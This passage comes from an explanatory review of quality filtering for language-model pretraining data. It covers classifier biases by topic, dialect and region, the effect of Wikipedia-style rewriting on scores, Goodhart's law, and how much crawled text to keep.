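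A grader also depends less on one genre, since a forum post that explains photosynthesis clearly can earn points without resembling an encyclopaedia. But the topic shifts in FineWeb-Edu show that grading criteria can also favour some topics over others, so Godey and colleagues chose broader criteria. In their test with 1.5-billion-parameter models and 50 billion tokens, FineWeb-Edu and the top tenth of pages ranked by their classifier gave the best results of the four datasets compared.

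Grading documents with a language model has not produced clearly better models than filtering with the best set of trusted examples. In the Nemotron-CC comparison, the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained on grades, and the DataComp-LM classifier, which was trained on examples, each led by 0.6 points on one of the two measures. In QuRating, grading beat filtering based on Wikipedia and books, but those had also been weak trusted sets in the DataComp-LM tests.

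A builder who uses a language model as a grader relies on the model's standard for what is "educational" or "coherent", which it learned from text that outsiders can't inspect. Meta has not released Llama 3's training data. According to Penedo and colleagues, Meta selected some of that data with the same technique, a classifier trained on model-written labels. Checks on graders often involve another model. Hugging Face compared candidate graders for FinePDFs with Claude Sonnet 4 on 10,000 samples and chose the one that agreed with it most closely.

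Wettig and colleagues checked their grader against human judgment. For each criterion, they picked two sets of 40 documents that differed clearly in quality, and GPT-3.5's choices matched theirs on at least 92% of the 1,600 possible pairs. But the test didn't include close cases, and most of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's errors were on pages that its grader had scored within a point of the threshold.

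## What quality scores measure

A quality score is a prediction that a document came from the trusted set or that a model grader would rate it highly. A reader may disagree with both predictions, and several studies have measured which traits, other than being good, a document needs to score highly.

### School newspapers and GPT-3's filter

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter by training a classifier to distinguish trusted text from ordinary text. The trusted text was 80 million words each from Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages, and the ordinary text was 240 million words from Common Crawl. The classifier sorted 91.7% of unseen documents correctly.

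"Whose Language Counts as High Quality?" tested whose writing got high scores using US high school newspapers, which offered many texts of one kind by people from different places. It scored 910,000 articles that 1,410 schools published between 2010 and 2019, then matched the schools to official data on their students, ZIP codes and counties.

Average scores were higher where homes were expensive (a correlation of 0.27) and where many adults had degrees (0.30), and lower in rural counties (−0.30). Rich areas also tend to be urban and educated, so Gururangan and colleagues ran a regression on 968 schools to separate the effects. With the other factors held fixed, each of these differences went with a rise of about one percentage point in a school's average score:

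- a county population that is 14 percentage points more urban
- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree
- a median home value twice as high
- four times as many students

Each effect is modest, but they add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 13 points between two schools of the same size and type if one is in a fully urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and the median home costs $800,000, and the other is in a fully rural county, in an area where the figures are 15% and $100,000. GPT-3's random selection rule magnifies such gaps at the lower end of the scale. It would keep articles that score 0.43 twice as often as articles that score 0.30, although it would discard over 98% of both.

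Still, these factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and some of the effects depend on what else the regression includes. Home values lose statistical significance when students' race is added, and both home values and rural location lose it when the county's vote in the 2016 presidential election is added. The effects of local education and school size remain statistically significant in every version.

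An article's subject affected its quality score much more than the school's location did. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on average than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using words like "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5. A cheerful interview with a graduating senior scored 0.001, while a report on Nike's advertisement with the football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99.

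The comparison of schools did not control for topic. If students in educated cities write more about elections and less about pizza, that could explain part of the gap. The schools also all used the same website template, and ZIP codes are a better measure of a school's surroundings than of the student who wrote the article. The study shows that the filter would have discarded more text from some places than from others, but it does not show that the classifier detects wealth or education in the writing.

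### Facts, exam grades and prizes

The same study compared the filter's scores with three kinds of human judgement. As mentioned earlier, the filter failed to separate reliable from unreliable news outlets, and its scores for individual articles make that failure look worse. An article that accused the German government of starving unvaccinated people scored 0.93. Another, which cited official birth statistics and then claimed that elites were plotting to "cull the masses", scored 0.98. Both use the vocabulary of ordinary political news, and the classifier judges articles only by their vocabulary.

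For the second comparison, Gururangan and colleagues scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. They depended far more on the exam question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are averaged 0.74, while essays on whether understanding ideas matters more than learning facts averaged 0.04. On the same question, highly graded essays scored about 8 points above poorly graded ones, so the scores reflected some of what examiners reward.

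The third comparison used books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. Non-fiction and novels scored well, unlike the poetry and plays mentioned earlier. The classifier compares poems with Wikipedia, news and books of every kind, few of which look like a poem, whereas a prize jury compares them with other poems.

None of these human standards is neutral either. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 count in which 84% of Pulitzer winners since 1918 were white and 84% were men. But a score that measured quality in a general sense should agree with at least one of the three standards, and this one didn't clearly agree with any of them.

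All these numbers describe one filter, GPT-3's, from 2020. Many later filters share its design, including those for the Pile, PaLM, DataComp-LM, Meta's first LLaMA model and the open dataset RedPajama. The LLaMA and RedPajama filters used pages cited by Wikipedia as their trusted text. A different trusted set can produce different preferences, so the results for GPT-3's filter don't necessarily apply to the others.

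### Topic and dialect in other filters

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested some of those other filters on 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page, which showed what each site was about and who had made it. The study scored another page from each site with the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier and versions of it trained on other trusted sets.

The table shows which topic had the largest share of its pages kept when a filter kept only the top 10% of all pages, and which had the largest share removed when it removed only the bottom 10%. A filter that ignored topic would keep about 10% of each topic's pages in the first case and remove about 10% in the second.

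| Trusted set | Topic kept most | Topic removed most |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit-linked pages and books | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia | Universities and research (26%) | Cleaning services (22%) |

Each filter favoured subjects common in its trusted set, which affected whose pages it kept. The first filter in the table kept 38% of news correspondents' pages in the strict scenario and removed 33% of home inspectors' pages in the mild one.

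The evidence for a bias towards high-status authors was weaker. Pages by people in less prestigious jobs got lower scores, but the relationship was small. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's scores and the size of its economy. They had also expected organizations to score higher than individuals, since organizations can pay for editing, but individuals scored higher. These results fit the doubts about the school newspapers. Topic explains a good deal of how these classifiers score pages, and an author's social position adds little.

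Dialect is a harder case, because people can write about any topic in any dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. They ran 16 filters, some for quality and others for language or toxicity, on web text in this variety and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language text. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions had learned their standard from Wikipedia, which contains little dialect.

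African American Language makes up 0.03% of documents in a sample of FineWeb but only 0.0009% in the filtered FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth as much. These documents were identified by a classifier developed on Twitter posts, which often made mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample of texts it had flagged in another web dataset, they found identifiable features of the variety in 45% of those it was least sure of and only 23% of those it was most sure of. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Part of what FineWeb-Edu lost was therefore probably junk, and the true loss of African American Language could be larger or smaller than thirtyfold.

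### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia's style

Comparisons between existing texts can't fully separate style from content, because people who write differently also tend to write about different things. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz tried to change the style while keeping the content the same. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 rewrite each one in the style of a Wikipedia article. The rewrites had to keep every fact, add nothing, and stay within 10% of the original length.

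They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and the two NVIDIA classifiers trained on other models' grades. All three score texts from 0 to 5, and the minimum for inclusion in FineWeb-Edu is 3.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly reached 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NVIDIA, Mistral's grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
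| NVIDIA, Nemotron's grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column comes from the paper's results section. The abstract instead gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even the lower figure is large for a classifier that accepted only about 7.5% of the pages in its own test.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave 0.52 to a review of a pleasant cup of tea with chocolate chips at the bottom. A rewritten version, headed "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea", got 2.76, which rounds up to a passing score. Rewriting also raised the score of a blogger's invitation to swap haiku from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson on binary code, which was already educational, stayed at about 4.2.

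The effect extends beyond chatty pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sorted FineWeb into 26 subject areas and tested 20,000 pages from each. The rewritten pages scored higher on average than the originals in all 26. Science pages scored among the highest both before and after rewriting, so the classifier's scores depend on subject as well as style.

Some of the increase may be legitimate. The FineWeb-Edu criteria explicitly reward clear, coherent writing and mark down disorganized pages, so a rewrite that turns a jumbled page into orderly paragraphs should score higher. But the criteria don't explain why a tea review should gain more than two points. The study didn't test any other style, such as a plain clean-up or a friendly tutorial, so its results don't show whether the classifiers respond to Wikipedia's style in particular or to any tidy prose from a language model. The rewriting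 model also sometimes broke its rules, as when it added a line recommending the material to educators at the end of the binary lesson.

The classifiers may have learned this from the model grader. To check, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students on a language-technology course grade 100 documents by the FineWeb-Edu criteria, with three students grading each document. Their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a slightly newer version of the model that had graded pages for FineWeb-Edu. This suggests that the grader is too generous and that a classifier that copies its grades will be too.

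The gap does not apply to web pages in general. The sample came from documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, and it was balanced to contain equal numbers at every grade, although most web pages get a 0 or a 1. One would expect the grader to do badly on these documents, so a random sample might show a smaller gap.

For ordinary pages, the main harm of a style bias is that the filter discards some good informal writing. The bias is more dangerous when someone exploits it deliberately. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that a person could get propaganda into a training set by first having a model reword it as an encyclopaedia article.

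### Better test scores and worse predictions

Strict filtering can raise a model's quiz scores while making it worse at predicting the trusted set. In *The data-quality illusion*, the first version of the Apple study, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in models with 350 million parameters, using the science quiz ARC-Easy and several trusted sets.

Very strict filtering clearly lowered quiz scores only when the trusted set was web mathematics, probably because the selected pages were too specialized. As filters became stricter, models eventually got worse at predicting the trusted text with every trusted set except the quiz itself. With two of the sets, the strictest filters made models worse at this than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl.

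A standard identity from information theory explains what this deterioration means. For a model that has learned the filtered text F perfectly, the average prediction loss (error) on the trusted set T is

loss on T = H(T) + KL(T ‖ F)

H(T) is the unpredictability of the trusted text, which filtering doesn't change. KL(T ‖ F), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the filtered text's distribution is from the trusted set's. If the loss rises, the divergence must have risen, so the stricter filter has selected text less like the trusted set. Real models don't learn their training text perfectly, so the measured loss is only a rough guide to the divergence.

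Nait Saada and colleagues explain the result by showing that the filter also selects within the trusted set. The classifier ranks documents by the ratio r(x) = p_T(x)/p_C(x), as before. A filter that keeps a share k of the crawl keeps every document whose ratio exceeds some threshold. Among these, the filtered text has the same proportions as the crawl, so the probability of document x is p_C(x)/k. Since p_C(x) = p_T(x)/r(x), this equals

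p_F(x) = p_T(x) / (k × r(x))

and it is zero for every document below the threshold. The filtered text is thus a reweighted trusted set from which the most web-like part is missing. In the earlier example with three kinds of text, a filter that keeps the top 21% of the crawl keeps all the encyclopaedic text and all the news. The formula gives 4.8% encyclopaedic text and 95.2% news. "Everything else" made up 10% of the trusted set, but none of it remains.

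This also explains why quiz scores can rise at the same time. The highest-scoring trusted documents are closer to the quiz questions than the others are, at least in the embeddings the researchers used. When the researchers continued training a larger model on KnowledgePile, a trusted set of scientific pages and papers, the top-scoring tenth improved the model's ARC-Easy result but the whole set did not. The high-scoring part may be better written or more accurate, as the researchers suggest. It may also just look more like a quiz, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

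The repeated-filtering test described earlier first used OpenOrca, a collection of questions answered by OpenAI's models, to select the top 20% of a crawl as a large trusted set. A second classifier, trained on that set, then selected a top 1% that was better for training than the full set.

In the 2026 revision of the study, Nait Saada and colleagues call this result "particularly striking" because builders spend so much on expanding their trusted sets. But the experiment lacks an obvious comparison with a third model, trained on the 1% of data that the first classifier scored highest. This would show whether the second round of filtering added anything or whether keeping 1% beats keeping 20%.

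Classifiers can also pick up accidental features. The texts in OpenOrca are shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. Removing the short examples from the trusted set did not eliminate this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also gave the classifier ordinary web pages of matching length. GPT-3's filter scored longer articles higher, although the two classifiers have the same design.

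### Data-conditioning

Nait Saada and colleagues also propose a test of quality that needs neither a benchmark nor a human judge. Suppose one has a clean collection of text and a dirty one. One model trains on the clean collection and another on the same amount of the dirty one, and both then try to predict new dirty text. If the clean-trained model does at least as well, the clean collection is better "data-conditioned":

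L(θ_clean, D_dirty) ≤ L(θ_dirty, D_dirty)

Here L is the average prediction loss on the second item in the brackets, and θ_clean and θ_dirty are the two trained models. Where this holds, there is no reason to train on the dirty text if enough clean text is available, even for a model that will mostly be used on dirty text.

The condition can hold because real training is imperfect, and a model may learn grammar faster from clean sentences than from garbled ones. With a perfect training procedure and unlimited data, the best preparation for dirty text would be training on dirty text. The name comes from optimization theory, where a well-conditioned problem is one that is easy to solve.

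The researchers first tried the test on text whose quality they controlled. They built a series of collections from one crawl, shuffling the tokens in a larger share of documents each time. As hoped, models trained on a cleaner collection usually predicted a dirtier one better than models trained on the dirtier one did. The exception was models trained on entirely unshuffled text, presumably because their training data contained no shuffled documents. The pattern changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so a developer could run the test on small models to save compute. However, the advantage of clean text narrowed as the amount of training text grew.

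The researchers then ran the test on collections selected with quality scores, and the pattern disappeared. Training on higher-scoring text did not generally help a model predict lower-scoring text. When they divided the crawl into bands by score, the middle bands did best. Models trained on pages with average scores predicted even the top 5% better than models trained on the top 5% itself. The researchers suggest the middle bands may contain more variety.

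So the score does not rank pages from clean to dirty the way shuffling does. But the criterion is demanding, and failing it doesn't prove that high-scoring pages are no better. A model trained on textbooks would probably predict football chat worse than a model trained on football chat, but few people would conclude that the textbooks are poor text. Shuffling changes documents in only one respect and keeps their topics and vocabulary, whereas bands of a quality score differ in topic, style and length all at once. The result is therefore good evidence that the score mixes topic, style and length together, as the newspaper and rewriting studies also found.

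### The defence that only results matter

A builder can accept all of this and still argue that the filter's purpose is to produce better models, and that if it does, a poem's low score doesn't matter. Plenty of evidence supports this defence. For example, Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu matched the final MMLU score of one trained on Matrix, another open dataset, after almost ten times fewer tokens. No study of style bias shows that the unfiltered web would have been a better choice at that scale. According to Deas and colleagues, most work on data selection now defines quality by performance on broad benchmarks.

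Which filtered dataset is better depends on the benchmark. *SmolLM2* (2025), a report on a small language model, compared models trained on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb-Edu or the DataComp-LM dataset. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on MMLU and two science tests, while the one trained on DataComp-LM scored higher on HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. The developers settled on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DataComp-LM. Su and colleagues applied both datasets' classifiers to the same crawl and listed the 1,000 websites that supplied the most documents each classifier rated as high-quality. Only 368 sites were on both lists. Two effective filters can thus select different sites, and the choice between them depends on what the model is for. It also depends on the model's size and training time, since *A Bitter Lesson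 for Data Filtering* found that the advantage of filtering can vanish.

Benchmark scores can also rise while a model's writing gets worse. Godey and colleagues showed this by deliberately training versions of their models on benchmark test questions. The MMLU score of their 8-billion-parameter model rose from 43.4% to 62.1%. But when increasingly contaminated versions continued short stories, a model judge's ratings for coherence, style and originality each fell by about half a point, while grammar hardly changed. New benchmarks might not have revealed this decline, because scores also rose on some tests the models had never seen, by 17 points in one case. Quality filtering is a much milder intervention than training on the answers, but a builder who chooses filters by benchmark scores alone would not notice a similar decline.

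The defence relies on usefulness, one of the five meanings of "quality", and measures it with a few dozen tests. These check truth only on the subjects they cover, so a model that learned the birth-rate conspiracy from the article that scored 0.98 would lose no points unless a question was about it. Good writing has almost no effect on the results, since selecting for it in the QuRating experiment did not raise benchmark scores. The results also don't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the text, or on whether the model has memorized a private document.

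The benchmarks also don't penalize a filter for removing a community's language. Deas and colleagues note that commonly used benchmarks draw on exam papers and video captions, which are unlikely to contain African American Language. A filter could remove all of it from the training data without lowering the model's scores, and the model would understand people who speak it less well.

A builder who cares about any of these properties has to test for it separately, but such tests can take little compute. Gururangan and colleagues found, without training any language models, that GPT-3's filter does not account for factual reliability. They suggest that the field build a standard set of such tests, so that anyone who publishes a filter can also report what it removes.

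## How much text to discard

After a classifier scores the crawl, developers must choose how much text to keep. The scores partly reflect topic and style, so a stricter cut-off selects more strongly for these as well as for any real quality they capture. In experiments, the best amount to keep has ranged from 3% of an already cleaned dataset to the entire crawl.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four mechanisms behind the law. In one of them, regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so selecting on the proxy also selects for whatever else raises it. A basketball team that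 drafts players by height alone gets very tall players, but not the best ones.

For a text filter, the simplest model is

score = quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A page's expected quality is then half its score. The top 10% of pages have an average score of 2.48, made up of 1.24 points of quality and 1.24 of error. For the top 1%, the average score is 3.77, with 1.88 points of each. The stricter filter therefore keeps pages that are better on average, even though their errors are also larger.

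Under these assumptions, discarding more text improves the average quality of what remains by less than the scores suggest, but never lowers it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls this a very weak form of the law and shows that the strong form appears when huge scoring errors are more common than exceptional quality. Among the top-scoring texts, higher scores then go with lower quality.

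A small example shows how average quality can rise and then fall as a filter discards more text. Of 1,000 pages, 600 have a quality of 1, 300 a quality of 2 and 100 a quality of 3. At each level of quality, the classifier scores one page in 50 three points too high and the rest correctly.

| Minimum score | Pages kept | Overrated pages among them | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 1.50 |
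| 2 | 412 | 5% | 2.21 |
| 3 | 118 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 4 | 20 | 100% | 1.50 |

Raising the minimum to 3 nearly doubles the average quality. Raising it to 4 undoes the whole gain, because no page deserves a 4 and only overrated pages get one. (A minimum of 5 would raise the average again, but would leave only eight pages.)

### Gao's experiment

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) is an early study of how strictly to filter training text for language models. Gao copied the design of GPT-3's filter, including its random rule for letting in some low-scoring pages. Gao trained the classifier to distinguish OpenWebText2, an open collection of pages linked from Reddit, from unfiltered Common Crawl. By varying the filter's strictness, Gao built six training sets that kept 59%, 36%, 24%, 17%, 12% and 7% of the crawl.

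Every set contained 40 gigabytes of text, so a stricter filter had to process more raw crawl to reach that size. Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set, and differences between the models therefore reflect the kind of text rather than the amount. The 13 test tasks included reading comprehension, common sense and science questions.

Some tasks showed no clear trend. On most of the others, accuracy rose as the filter became stricter and then fell. The turning point varied by task, so the experiment doesn't give a single minimum retention rate for builders to follow. But on almost all tasks, some looser filter beat the one that kept 7%, so the best tested rate was usually 12% or higher.

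Gao suspected regressional Goodhart and ran a second test to see what kinds of text the filter was removing. Another classifier estimated how much of each training set resembled a collection of books. If the filter favoured good writing in general, this share should have risen as the filter became stricter. It stayed roughly flat until the filter was discarding about 60% of pages, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage from a novel, fell later, when the filter was discarding roughly 80% of pages.

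This suggests that the filter was removing whole kinds of text that some tasks needed, rather than making random errors, as one would expect from a classifier that had learned to recognize what Reddit users link to. The evidence is limited because Gao trained only one model per setting, and the error bars cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs.

Gao also notes that GPT-3's builders discarded about 98.7% of their crawl, far more than Gao did at any setting in the experiment. That figure seems to include duplicates, so GPT-3's classifier may have been no stricter than Gao's harshest setting.

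### Why DataComp-LM found that stricter was better

Li and colleagues tried three cut-offs with their best classifier, training a 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens each time.

| Share of documents kept | Core score | MMLU (%) | Score on all 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 | 21.4 |
| 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 | 20.3 |

The 10% filter, the strictest in the comparison, scored clearly higher than the others on the core tasks and MMLU. On the full set of tasks, it matched the 15% filter. An even stricter filter might have scored lower, but the comparison stops at 10%.

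The trusted set probably explains most of the disagreement with Gao. When Li and colleagues used Gao's trusted set, OpenWebText2, and kept 10% of the text, the core score was 34.7. A model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb, a web dataset cleaned with rules but no quality classifier, scored 36.9. RefinedWeb isn't identical to the text they were filtering, but the gap suggests that strict filtering with OpenWebText2 did harm in their experiments too. The trusted examples that worked best for them, machine-written answers and Reddit explanations, were a closer proxy for what the benchmarks test. With a better proxy, a builder can discard more text before the proxy's errors outweigh the benefit of filtering.

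The percentages are also shares of different starting data. Gao filtered the crawl directly, whereas Li and colleagues applied their classifier after rules and duplicate removal had already discarded most of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* reports that 2.1% of the tokens in a sample of raw crawl survived the whole DataComp-LM pipeline. Keeping "10%" in that pipeline is therefore much more selective than keeping 7% in Gao's.

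Two filters can also keep the same amount of text but select different pages. *FLUX* (2026), a project to build a web dataset, accepts a page if either of two classifiers scores it highly enough. It reports an average benchmark score of 50.65% when keeping 26.9% of tokens and 50.25% when keeping 31.1%, and concludes that keeping more text made the models worse. But another pair of cut-offs kept 26.4% and gave a score of 50.28%, hardly better than the looser filter's. These small differences are better explained by which pages passed, or by chance, than by how much text was kept.

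### Running out of good text

Gao and the DataComp-LM team had more raw crawl than they needed, so they could filter strictly without shortening their training runs. Developers of large models have less text to spare. A common rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens for a model with a trillion parameters, and many developers train on more than that.

Filters that remove 90% of the cleaned crawl leave too little unique text to match the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. The DataComp-LM dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, but Su and colleagues estimate that only about 1 trillion remain after near-copies are removed. The corresponding figures for FineWeb-Edu are 1.3 trillion and 0.2 trillion. Reaching 15 trillion tokens with DataComp-LM's unique text would take 15 passes, which would be equivalent to only about 10 trillion fresh tokens under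 the formula for repeated text given earlier.

NVIDIA built the Nemotron-CC dataset in response to this shortage. Su and colleagues pooled the choices of several classifiers and stopped applying rule-based filters to pages that the classifiers rated highly. On 13 crawls, those filters had been removing 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as good.

A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model also rewrote 403 billion tokens of low-quality pages into 336 billion tokens of encyclopaedic prose. From 451 billion tokens of high-quality pages, it produced 1.5 trillion tokens in five forms, including questions with answers, summaries and lists of facts. The finished dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are unique web text and 1.9 trillion are machine-written.

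Su and colleagues compared whole datasets in the same way as they had compared classifiers, with 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1 trillion tokens.

| Web dataset | Unique web tokens (trillions) | MMLU (%) | Average of ten tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DataComp-LM | 1.0 | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, all | 4.4 | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, best part | 0.6 | 59.0 | 60.1 |

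For a run of this length, the small, strictly selected part performed best by a wide margin, but almost half of it is machine-written questions and answers, a format close to that of the benchmarks. The full dataset matched DataComp-LM and contains four times as much unique text to use in a longer run.

Su and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3% on MMLU, against 65.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 model of the same size and training length. On the other nine tasks, both models averaged 64.1%. The models differ in many ways besides their web text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the extra tokens.

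### Looser filters for larger runs

If longer training runs need more text, the best share of text to keep should rise with the amount of computing. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from Apple, tested this with a filter that ranks pages by their resemblance to benchmark questions. The researchers trained models on the top 3%, 10% and 30% of Nemotron-CC, and on all of it. They measured training in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), which total roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

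The best share was 3% for runs below 10²¹ FLOPs and 10% at around 10²². Their projections put it at 30% beyond 10²³. They summarized the trend as

F = 0.00004 × C^0.25

Here F is the best percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of FLOPs. A run with 10,000 times as much compute should keep ten times as much text. None of these runs repeated any text, so the trend isn't just due to avoiding repetition. Larger models seem better able to learn from messy pages.

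In the formula, the best share to keep reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, less than a tenth of the computing that *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites for a current leading model. This isn't advice to keep everything, because the researchers fitted the trend to much smaller runs and say that another curve may fit better near 100%. Their full dataset, Nemotron-CC, had also already been cleaned and partly rewritten. The best share rose much more slowly when they trained a model of fixed size for longer.

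Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with classifiers trained on ordinary trusted sets and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. They recommend using filters to remove bad text at scale rather than to select a tiny "golden" subset.

### Keeping the whole crawl

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* takes the argument for looser filters to its limit. Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked which dataset gives the best model when computing is no constraint. They defined the value of a dataset D as

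L*(D) = the lowest loss that any model size and any number of training steps achieves on D

Gao and the DataComp-LM team gave every model the same amount of text after filtering. The Stanford team instead started every filter with the same raw crawl, so if a filter discarded 98% of it, the model had to train repeatedly on the remaining 2%.

They drew a random pool of 670 million tokens from the DataComp-LM crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

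| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Little repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| All rule-based cleaning, as in RefinedWeb | 13% |
| Full DataComp-LM pipeline | 2.1% |

They then trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for varying lengths of time. They scored each model by its average loss on three cleaned or machine-written datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, so if anything the test text favoured the filters. For the smallest model, training on the raw pool showed no sign of ever beating training on the four looser selections. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw pool beat all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner.

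The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which severely handicaps a model with a billion parameters. The researchers therefore tried again with 100 million tokens from that pipeline, but training on the raw pool still gave better results.

Next they deliberately added two kinds of junk: invented words made of random letters, and extra web pages with their words in random order. Both made small models worse. At 330 million parameters, though, adding shuffled pages eventually gave a lower loss than the raw pool alone, even when the shuffled pages outnumbered the real ones. The exception was the largest amount, eight times the size of the pool, where the loss was still higher when training stopped but was continuing to fall.

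Shuffled pages can help because they keep some information. For example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. A large enough model can apparently learn such associations without confusing scrambled text with ordinary prose. The researchers show that a very simple mathematical model behaves the same way, storing several unrelated tasks without interference unless it has too little capacity.

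Gold and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. They trained a German model only on text that their rule-based filters had rejected, and it still learned something, although it did worse than all their other models.

### False text that looks like good text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto make an exception for text that is wrong but otherwise resembles good text. A model can learn to treat scrambled pages as a separate kind of document, but a fluent article that names Copenhagen as the capital of France looks like an accurate one. They expect a model trained on enough such articles to learn the wrong capital.

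Their appendix works out when a filter would help. Suppose that a share p of the training text relevant to a question gives the right answer. A filter keeps a share a of that text and a share b of the text that gives a wrong answer. After filtering, the share that is right becomes

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If p is 90% and the filter keeps half of the correct text but only a quarter of the incorrect text, p′ is 94.7%. If the filter keeps the same share of both, p′ equals p and the model just has less text to train on.

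The formula makes the exception a weak argument for existing quality filters. GPT-3's classifier didn't distinguish reliable news outlets from unreliable ones, so for news its a and b would be about equal. Filtering out false text would require a different test, because word counts and tidy prose don't show whether a text is true.

To estimate how common such text is, the researchers searched the crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, judge whether each page supported the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. For medical genetics the figures were 2.80 and 0.23, and for world religions 5.89 and zero. These results are encouraging for exam subjects, but few people spread lies about subjects like astronomy. The check provides little evidence about health scams or political conspiracy theories, where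 false pages could outnumber true ones.

### What remains untested at the scale of leading models

The Stanford team also varied the pool from 670 million to 10 billion tokens and trained models of up to 7 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw crawl overtook one trained on RefinedWeb-style cleaned data after about one pass over the smallest pool, three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens, and ten passes over the largest. An 80-million-parameter model trained on the raw crawl never did on the largest pool. So a bigger crawl needs a bigger model and much more training before filtering stops helping.

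They extend these trends to all 240 trillion tokens of the DataComp-LM crawl and estimate that leaving the crawl unfiltered would work best at about 10³⁰ FLOPs. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for current leading models, and ten times a forecast for 2030. One version of the estimate assumes four passes over the crawl, which would imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The crawl is also 24,000 times larger than any pool they tested, and they made the projection only for rule-based cleaning, not for the stricter DataComp-LM filter.

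Filtering still helps at the scales developers have tested directly. *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained models with Google's Gemma 3 design on 172 billion tokens, and filtered text gave significantly better results than a random sample on eight tasks. The Apple study includes a longer run, which trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens. Adding the DataComp-LM classifier to rule-based cleaning raised the MMLU score from 54.6% to 63.1%, but the average of the other nine tasks rose only from 64.2% to 65.0%.

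The Stanford team's results on unfiltered text also come only from dense models, in which every parameter processes every token. Many large models use a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few parts of the network, and the team suspects that this design may be less stable on messy text. They did not test whether the benefit lasts through the later training that turns a model into an assistant, or how it changes when developers add synthetic text. A small random sample also contains far fewer duplicates than the full crawl. Their pool ends before 2023, so it contains little text from chatbots, and they say it is unclear whether more would do harm.

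## The circularity of training a model to judge data

Quality filters can produce better models, but that doesn't settle whether a filter's standard of quality is the right one. A sceptic can argue that training a model to judge data is circular:

1. A web crawl is too large for people to read, so a model has to judge it.
2. The model gets its standard from its own training data or from the labels it learns to predict.
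3. Either people vetted those texts and labels, in which case they are few and unlike most of the crawl, or nobody vetted them.
4. Builders measure the model's accuracy against labels from the same source.

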